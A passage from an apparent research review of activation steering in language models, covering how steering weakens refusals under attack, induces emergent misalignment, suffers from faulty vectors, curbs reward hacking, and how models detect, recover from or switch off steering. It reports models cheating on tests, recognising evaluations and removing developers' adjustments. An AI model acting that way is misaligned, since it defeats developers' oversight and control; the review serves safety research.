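| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
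| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

A developer who tested only plainly harmful requests would have noticed little or nothing in three of the four models. Goyal and Daumé describe the loss in Llama-3.1-8B as 35% to 55%, depending on the method. These are percentages of the starting score of 0.55, so the absolute losses were 0.19 to 0.30.

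One method removed the true refusal direction from the over-refusal vector before applying it. In Llama-3.1-8B, safety then fell by only 0.03 on plainly harmful requests, but by 0.25 under attack. Removing a known overlap therefore isn't enough to preserve safety under attack, even though it helped in Li and colleagues' experiments. Goyal and Daumé attribute this to attack prompts making the activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer apparently harmless requests then also makes it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones.

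Models steered to rely on information in the prompt instead of on what they had learned in training showed a similar pattern. They became better at using corrected information and could still answer from memory when the prompt contained none, but irrelevant text misled them more often.

These results suggest that common checks on steered training are too narrow. The group that introduced preventative steering checked for wider damage using the MMLU exam. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments, MMLU accuracy fell significantly in only one of the 20 combinations of model and method, while the models became less safe under attack in all 20.

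*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) describes another side effect that overall scores can hide. In pretrained models, steering meant to reduce social bias suppressed stereotyped outputs, but in the fine-tuned versions it mostly suppressed unrelated outputs. The proposed explanation, still a hypothesis, is that fine-tuning makes activations vary along fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours become entangled. If so, a steering vector could become less specific as training proceeds.

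### Amplifying what fine-tuning changed

Another way to build a steering vector is to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on insecure code, ran the fine-tuned and original versions on the same 6,000 programming requests, and averaged the difference in activations. They added three times this average difference to each original model at two to four neighbouring layers, while it processed the prompt and generated its first few tokens. The table shows the share of 313 harmful requests that received a harmful and coherent answer.

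| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

In Qwen3.5-27B, vectors from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rate of harmful answers, so the effect doesn't depend on code.

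Cao and colleagues conclude that steering causes more severe misalignment than fine-tuning, but their comparison doesn't match the two methods for strength. At a strength of 3, the vector is larger than the average shift that fine-tuning produced. Adding it at four successive layers could produce roughly twelve times that shift, because the residual stream carries each addition forward. The test also measures compliance with harmful requests, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* distinguishes from emergent misalignment. The vectors came from models that the researchers had trained on bad data, so the result provides little evidence about vectors with harmless origins.

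A comparison with secure code supports this last point. Cao and colleagues built a vector in the same way from a model fine-tuned on secure code, and steering Qwen3.5-27B with it produced no harmful answers. They didn't rescale the two vectors to the same length, so a shorter secure-code vector might explain some of the difference. The results are also somewhat unstable. Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers to 23.3% of requests in the main comparison and 33.6% in a comparison of layers, with what appear to be the same settings.

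The method might be useful for checking a model after training-time steering. Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 gave almost no harmful answers on this test, but amplifying the change in its activations revealed a harmful tendency. A developer could subtract the original model's activations from those of a model trained with steering, amplify the difference, and see which behaviours appear. If no harmful behaviour appeared, that would be only weak evidence that the model was safe. The model fine-tuned on secure code gave harmful answers to 9.9% of requests, yet its vector produced none, so the average shift in activations did not capture whatever had weakened the model's refusals.

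Such a check would also have to cover several strengths. In a separate test of steering the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of harmful answers was 0.3% at strength 1, 37.4% at 2.5, 12.8% at 3 and 0% at 5. At strength 5, only four of the 313 answers were coherent, so the model hadn't become safe again.

### Vectors that point the wrong way

Some unintended changes come from faults in the vector itself. In 2024 Daniel Tan, David Chanin and colleagues showed that a steering vector can work on some inputs and have the opposite effect on others. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as finding that the standard kind of vector shifts behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs.

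This would matter a lot in training. Suppose fitting the bad examples requires a trait level of 1, and a vector adds 2 on most prompts but subtracts 1 on the rest. If the weights can distinguish the two kinds of prompt, the toy model of compensation predicts a final level of −1 on the first kind and 2 on the second. The level on the second kind is twice what ordinary training would have produced, even though the vector raises the trait on average.

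A vector can also have the opposite of its intended effect overall. Azizi and colleagues built vectors from 20 pairs of examples for each of four aims: positive sentiment, honest disagreement, respectful answers and refusal of harmful requests. They tested the vectors in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For three of the aims, they found vectors that steered at least one model away from the intended behaviour. Adding the vector meant to strengthen refusal lowered Qwen's refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer, and Llama's from 62% to between 24% and 52%.

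Their explanation depends on how sensitive the model is to small changes in the vector. For a small change *d*, the loss that measures the intended behaviour is approximately

*L*(*v* + *d*) ≈ *L*(*v*) + *g*·*d* + ½*d*ᵀ*Hd*,

where *g* is the gradient with respect to the vector, and the matrix *H* describes how that gradient itself changes. The researchers call directions in which *H* is large "sharp". A small change along one of these can have a large effect that varies from input to input. Only 1% to 5% of a typical vector's squared length lay along the 15 sharpest directions, but a small share can matter a lot. If 2% lies along a direction with a curvature of 100 and the rest along directions with a curvature of 1, the 2% contributes two thirds of the total (2 out of 2.98).

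Removing the sharp part changed the vectors very little (their cosine with the originals stayed above 0.97), but the cleaned refusal vectors raised the refusal rate to 88–98% in Qwen and 74–76% in Llama. Nearly parallel vectors can have opposite effects on behaviour, which is another reason not to judge a vector by its cosine with another. Reversing the sign of the faulty vector helped less. At one layer in Qwen, the reversed vector gave a refusal rate of 68%, compared with 98% for the cleaned one.

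Subtracting a cleaned vector weakened refusals more than subtracting the original did, so cleaning didn't make the vectors inherently safe. The evidence that sharp directions are adversarial is also less uniform than the title suggests. Steering along them produced the wrong behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs, but steering along random directions did so on 60% to 86% in most conditions. The refusal rates also depend on how the researchers counted refusals. Unsteered Mistral refused 12% of harmful requests according to a keyword search but 52% according to a language model.

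Using a vector with the wrong sign is a particular danger in preventative steering. A developer who means to add an unwanted trait might subtract it instead, and in experiments, subtracting traits during training has strengthened them. Testing the vector on the finished model first would often reveal the mistake, although Grant and colleagues' pirate-speech vector had no visible effect beforehand and still protected the model during training.

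### Errors in the contrast data

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested how steering is affected when some of the paired examples behind a vector are wrong, in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*. They used Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, with 800 pairs for each of six behaviours, including power-seeking and a survival instinct. Steering mostly kept working when up to 10% to 20% of the pairs were wrong, but beyond that the effects could be dramatic.

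The kind of error matters. If someone swaps the labels on a fraction *p* of randomly chosen pairs, the expected vector becomes

(1 − 2*p*)*v*.

Swapping 20% of the labels shortens the vector by 40% but doesn't change its direction, so a developer can compensate by raising the steering strength. Replacing some examples with random text also shortened the vector and hardly changed its direction.

Examples of a different behaviour do more damage because they turn the vector. If *w* is the vector for the other behaviour, the result is roughly

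(1 − *p*)*v* + *pw*.

Two of the behaviours in the study, coordinating with other AIs and resisting correction, had vectors with a cosine of −0.67. If both vectors have length 1 and 30% of the pairs meant to show coordination actually show resistance to correction, the combined vector's component along the coordination direction falls from 1 to 0.50, while its component along the resistance direction rises from −0.67 to −0.17. Steering with the combined vector therefore promotes coordination less and discourages resistance to correction less. When the two behaviours were similar, such as coordination and power-seeking (cosine 0.80), mixing in pairs from the other behaviour sometimes improved steering towards the intended one, but it still added a bias towards the other.

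Replacing the ordinary average with one that gives less weight to distant points removed most of these effects and barely changed vectors built from clean data. It worked less well when the contaminating behaviour resembled the intended one, because the bad examples then lie among the good ones. Most of the other robust averaging methods Anderson and colleagues tried didn't help.

Extraction can produce similar errors without malicious interference. For example, Grant and colleagues' first evil vector for Qwen3-4B mostly represented refusal. A robust average wouldn't have helped, because there were no good examples to recover.

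### Better vectors and more selective steering

Several of these studies propose repairs. Xiong and colleagues built a compliance vector from a mixture of harmless instructions and harmful prompts. In a preliminary test, it weakened safeguards less than the original vector did and kept most of the original's usefulness. They also recommend retesting the model whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. Goyal and Daumé give reason for caution about the first proposal. All five of their methods took account of refusal in some way, but safety under attack still fell. They add that tuning a vector on known attacks may not protect against new ones.

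Developers can also steer only when a model's activations call for it. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used a cap,

*h′* = *h* − max(0, *v*·*h* − *τ*)*v*,

where *v* has length 1 and *τ* is a threshold. With a threshold of 2, an activation whose component along *v* is 1 stays as it is, and one with a component of 5 drops to 2. Subtracting 3 every time would give −2 and 2, disturbing an activation that needed no correction.

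The researchers tested the method on Qwen3.5-27B with programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that the model could pass only by cheating. They took the cheating direction from a small set of the model's own transcripts, comparing passages where it chose to cheat with passages where it declined. Without steering, the model cheated on 27% of the faulty problems and solved 75% of the original, correct versions. Capping reduced cheating to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability. When the researchers instead added a vector optimised for the purpose, the model never cheated and solved 82% of the original problems. Steering therefore doesn't always involve a trade-off between control and ability, at least for one model and one kind of task.

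A prompt listing principles against cheating also worked well, reducing the rate to 2%. Meek and colleagues expect prompts to become less reliable over long sessions, which would favour steering. The vectors also reduced cheating on 309 questions that didn't involve programming, although the researchers had to choose new thresholds using other examples and retrain some of the vectors for the new task.

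Adding the cheating direction while the model wrote short stories made characters who faced an awkward question lie more often. Subtracting it made them more honest, but the effect was smaller. A developer who added this direction during training to prevent cheating should therefore test the finished model for changes in honesty.

A cap would also behave differently from a fixed vector during training. Wherever the component along *v* exceeds the threshold, the cap sets it to a constant, so no gradient passes back along *v*. This blocks learning along that direction, as concept ablation does, and training might re-encode the concept elsewhere. Below the threshold, the cap has no effect. Evidence that capping has few side effects in a finished model therefore doesn't show that it would have equally few in training.

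### Steering by developers

OpenAI has steered GPT-4o in research, and Anthropic published a case study in 2024 on steering a Claude model to reduce social bias. Goyal and Daumé cite the Anthropic study as evidence that steering with sparse autoencoder features can reduce a model's abilities.

There is less evidence about released products. Anderson and colleagues write that widely used products are beginning to include steering, but they don't name any. Korznikov and colleagues used a public API to steer a production model with a seemingly harmless feature, and this weakened its refusals. Their result shows that at least one service let users steer a model, but not that the developer had steered it before release. Anthropic's reported use of inoculation in production training involved prompts, so it isn't evidence that any company has trained a released model with steering vectors.

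## Whether models notice or resist steering, and whether its effects last

Gradient descent can get around a steering vector without the model representing the vector. A stronger worry is that the model itself might detect and counteract steering, including steering its developers want. Researchers have found some behaviours that resemble this, mostly in models that have finished training.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

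In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models to explain everyday tasks while adding a vector for an unrelated subject at every token. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. The model began by describing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability, with a stray reference to a law of optics. Another model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

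The researchers calibrated each vector's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 on average. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in less than 1%. Without steering, no model started again in 7,892 trials. Vectors built from random Wikipedia topics gave a similar improvement rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on how researchers construct the vector. Recovery was most common slightly below the calibrated strength, and stronger vectors often produced only repetitive text.

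These rates include only explicit restarts, so they miss any recovery that happens without one. Only one large model recovered often, and its size, architecture or training could be the reason.

Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the question if it drifted off-topic raised its rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also made restarts more common, but each restart was no more likely to improve the answer.

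To find out what triggers a restart, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering. It restarted after 7% to 13.5% of them, while the steered model restarted on 2% to 3% of the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the model doesn't need to detect the steering vector.

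It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself, because the vector is still active. Steered text scored 8.7 without on-topic text before it and 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matched length. Text after the model's own corrections scored 54.5. On-topic context therefore accounts for just under half of the improvement. The rest could come from internal processes that offset the vector, or the corrections could be unusually helpful context. The comparison may also favour the corrections, because the researchers took them from episodes in which the model had recovered.

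Some evidence suggests that the model's internal features contribute to recovery. Setting 26 sparse autoencoder latents to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas setting matched random latents to zero gave a rate of 4.2%. But about half of the 26 were at least as active on on-topic text as on off-topic text, so they don't simply detect distraction.

The experiment provides little evidence about steering that a developer wants. McKenzie and colleagues chose concrete, irrelevant subjects because models have trouble recognising abstract steering as out of place. A vector for sycophancy changes the manner of an answer more than its subject, so it produces fewer obvious mistakes for the model to correct. The researchers leave open what happens when steering concerns honesty or harmful content.

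This kind of recovery also can't occur when a model trains on fixed answers, as in most experiments with preventative steering, because the model doesn't write the text. It could occur in reinforcement learning, where a restart that leads to a correct answer would earn a reward and become more common. Kaczér and colleagues' 3B model showed no sign of recovering in this way, since its accuracy stayed very low while they steered it during reinforcement learning, but a larger model might behave differently.

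A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, argues that the ability to recover from steering could spread quickly among models, as the ability to recognise tests did. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus remarked that one test looked unrealistic. By February 2026, the evaluator Apollo couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had shown little deception partly because it recognised the tests. Llama-3.3-70B, which rarely recovered, dates from December 2024, so newer models may already recover more often. The experiment is worth repeating on them, but a low rate in one model doesn't establish a trend.

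### Detecting an injected vector

A model could also respond to the vector itself. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether a vector was present and which concept it represented. Some training examples used a concept vector, some a random vector and some no vector. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it hadn't trained on and named 71.2% of the concepts. None of the seven reported a vector when there was none.

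A simple statistical model explains why such training can work. If activations vary naturally with covariance Σ, the signal available to the best detector is

*ε*√(*v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*).

In one dimension, this is the size of the added shift divided by the usual spread of the activations. A shift of 2 is easy to detect if activations normally vary by 0.5, and hard to detect if they vary by 5. Detection should therefore rise sharply with steering strength. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was 0% at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

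The detectors recognised a narrower range of vectors than the headline figure suggests. When Rivera and Africa built vectors by other methods, Gemma detected 64% to 96% of those whose cosine similarity to the kind used in training was about 0.7 or more, but at most 9% of those below 0.3. The model had learned to recognise a family of directions rather than disturbances in general.

Training the models to detect steering also did not protect them from it. When the researchers steered five of the models towards specific wrong answers to factual questions, all five gave those answers more often after detection training than before it.

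| Model | Vectors detected after training | Steering succeeded before training | Steering succeeded after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Some of the increase comes from the original models giving incoherent answers, which couldn't count as the intended wrong answer. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the original Qwen2.5-32B's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the intended wrong answer more often.

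Rivera and Africa offer two explanations for why models can detect steering without resisting it. The first is that detection and resistance depend on different computations. In Gemma, the effects of different vectors gradually rotated towards a shared direction in the later layers, and the model based its report on that direction. This process does not remove the vector's effect on the answer, and training rewarded only the report. The second is that fine-tuning damaged the models. Gemma's score on the MMLU exam fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and Qwen2.5-32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23% even without steering.

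Preventative steering puts much less training pressure on a model to detect steering than Rivera and Africa's method did. They rewarded correct reports and varied whether a vector was present. A developer who adds the same vector to every example does neither. Later layers may still learn to respond differently to the vector, which can make the model's behaviour depend on whether the vector is present, even if the model can't report it.

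Some models can detect steering vectors without being trained to. According to *Latent Introspection* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-32B can detect concepts that researchers injected earlier in a conversation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability in Gemma 3 27B to features that respond to many kinds of injected vector and suppress other features that favour answering "no". At a moderate injection strength, the model reported 10.8% of injections and gave no false alarms. Removing its refusal direction raised detection to 63.8%, perhaps because refusal training had taught the model to deny having internal states, but also produced false alarms in 7.3% of trials. An intervention on refusal can therefore also make a model more likely to report steering.

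The same study tested OLMo-3.1-32B after each stage of its training. The model couldn't tell steered from unsteered trials after pretraining or after training to imitate fixed answers, but it could after preference training with DPO. The ability to detect steering can therefore be a by-product of ordinary training. It is still unknown whether steering a model during DPO would strengthen or weaken that ability.

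Researchers dispute what such reports mean. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that detection can be accurate but asks whether models represent their own states or merely react to an irregularity. Either mechanism could change how the model then behaves, which is the more pressing issue for a developer.

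### A tool for switching steering off

A model came closer to acting against steering in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026). Berg and Kaiser told OLMo-2-32B that they had applied an "adjustment" to its internals, without saying what the adjustment did, and let the model write some text. They then gave it tools to control the adjustment. When the adjustment was a steering vector for negative states such as distress and dread, the model regularly removed it, at a rate that depended on the vector's strength. It removed random vectors significantly less often. It didn't tend to use the tools to induce positive states.

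The model could see the gloomy text it had written under steering, so it may have been reacting to that text rather than to the vector. It also had a ready-made way to remove the steering, which a model in training doesn't have. The result is still relevant to agents that can change their own settings, because they might switch off a developer's steering.

Berg and Kaiser also found that steering can still affect a model after it is switched off. In another experiment, they kept a conversation's text fixed and steered the model only while it processed the passages about one of two meaningless "zones". They then switched the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. In five of seven models, positive steering made the model clearly more likely to choose the steered zone, and negative steering made it less likely. Only the stored computations for the earlier text could carry this effect.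 Those computations disappear when the conversation ends, so they can't explain changes that remain after training.

### Self-repair without learning

A network can offset an intervention even when its weights are fixed. When researchers delete part of a model, later parts often make up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that later layers of a language model compensated for deleted ones, and named this form of self-repair the Hydra effect. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda later concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

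Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of it does have one. They gave four models true and false statements to judge, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the signal behind the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they changed the signal gradually. A value of *λ* = 1 leaves it unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the correct verdict, and in 68 of them the contribution followed a straight line:

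*E*(*λ*) = *a* + *γλ*.

Suppose *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = −1.5. The component contributes −1 in the normal model, which counts against the correct verdict, and 0.5 when the signal is removed. On the straight-line account, the component follows the same rule in both cases, and its contribution rises only because the signal no longer lowers it. A researcher who compared only these two cases might instead think that the component had switched on to repair the damage.

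Ahmad and colleagues call components with a negative *γ* counterweights, and found 52 of them. The lines also predicted results at intermediate doses not used to fit them. The strength of a component's response correlated with how closely its weights lined up with the neurons that carried the signal, which supports the claim that the response was already built in. However, most of the evidence comes from one true-or-false task, for which the researchers selected components whose weights relate to words for truth and falsity. They also tested the rule in an older model, GPT-2 Small, on identifying a sentence's indirect object. Seven of the ten attention heads that their intervention could reach followed the rule, all as counterweights. Whether the rule holds when a model writes a long answer is unknown.

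Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, propose a broader kind of correction, in which later layers pull disturbed activations back towards normal regions. When they passed artificial activations through several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the later layers gradually processed them more like activations from real text. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations for refusing and complying fell into separate regions, and steering at a single token position was enough to move the model from one to the other. Steering might therefore have little effect until the vector is strong enough to push the activation across a boundary.

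Self-repair counteracts a steering vector the first time the vector is present, before any weights change, and stops when the vector is removed. Learned compensation builds up over many updates and remains in the weights. Researchers can distinguish the two by testing the same vector on the model before and after training. When Bhalla and colleagues did this with a refusal vector, it had less effect after training, which can't be explained only by self-repair that was already present before training.

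Self-repair could still change the result of training by weakening the vector's effect. In the toy model of compensation, a vector of strength 2 leaves the trait at −1 when the level in the data is 1. If counterweights cancelled 30% of the vector's effect, only 1.4 would remain, and the trait would end at −0.4. This assumes that counterweights also offset an added signal, but Ahmad and colleagues only tested weakening or reversing the signal.

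### Steering written into the weights

Steering can also become permanent if developers build it into the weights. For a direction *d* of length 1, they replace each matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream with

*W′* = *W* ± *a dd*ᵀ*W*.

The minus sign weakens the matrix's output along *d*, removing it when *a* = 1, while the plus sign amplifies any existing output along *d*. Glass and colleagues used the minus sign to suppress refusal and the plus sign to shorten answers, then fine-tuned all the weights of five models on ordinary data. The edited models regained much of their refusal behaviour after being trained to imitate fixed answers, although the edit itself stayed almost intact. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, an earlier workshop version of the study, reached the same conclusion.

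The next table shows how much of each edit's effect survived. A value of 100% means the behaviour didn't change after the edit, 0% means it returned to its original level, and a value above 100% means fine-tuning strengthened the effect.

| Model | Less refusal, after imitation | Less refusal, after reinforcement learning | Shorter answers, after imitation | Shorter answers, after reinforcement learning |
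| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 100% | 118% | 109% |
| Llama-3-8B | 56% | 101% | 122% | 102% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15% | 98% | 29% | 113% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −4% | 89% | −3% | 96% |

On average, the refusal edit lost 69% of its effect after imitation training and 2% after reinforcement learning. Glass and colleagues attribute the losses to pressure from the training data. The imitation data contained some refusals but few examples that specifically rewarded long answers. The two kinds of training used different datasets and settings, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning generally removes less of an edit's effect.

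The brevity results fit this explanation less well. The edit shortened SOLAR's answers from 127 tokens to 72, but after imitation they were back to 128, even though the data put little obvious pressure on length. Qwen also lost most of the effect, though this was only about ten tokens because its answers were already short. Perhaps the data favoured longer answers in ways nobody measured, or some models revert to their original behaviour more easily.

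SOLAR's complete recovery of refusal is also partly misleading. The same training raised the unedited SOLAR's refusal rate from 60% to 79%, while the edited model reached only 62%. Compared with the unedited model after this training, the edit kept about 23% of its effect.

Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random ones, but almost at right angles to the change that would have undone the edit. Finding an edit still in the weights therefore doesn't show that it still works. Glass and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the refusals that returned no longer depend on the original direction. If so, steering along it again would have little effect.

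Unlike these edited models, models trained with preventative steering contain no deliberate edit that could survive. Their low level of the unwanted trait might last, although Grant and colleagues' gradient measurements suggest that later training on similar data could quickly bring the trait back. To test this, researchers could fine-tune a steered model and the original on the same small set of bad examples, without steering, and compare how fast each learns the trait. They would also need to try ordinary data, since Glass and colleagues' edited models regained refusals after training on data that contained very few.
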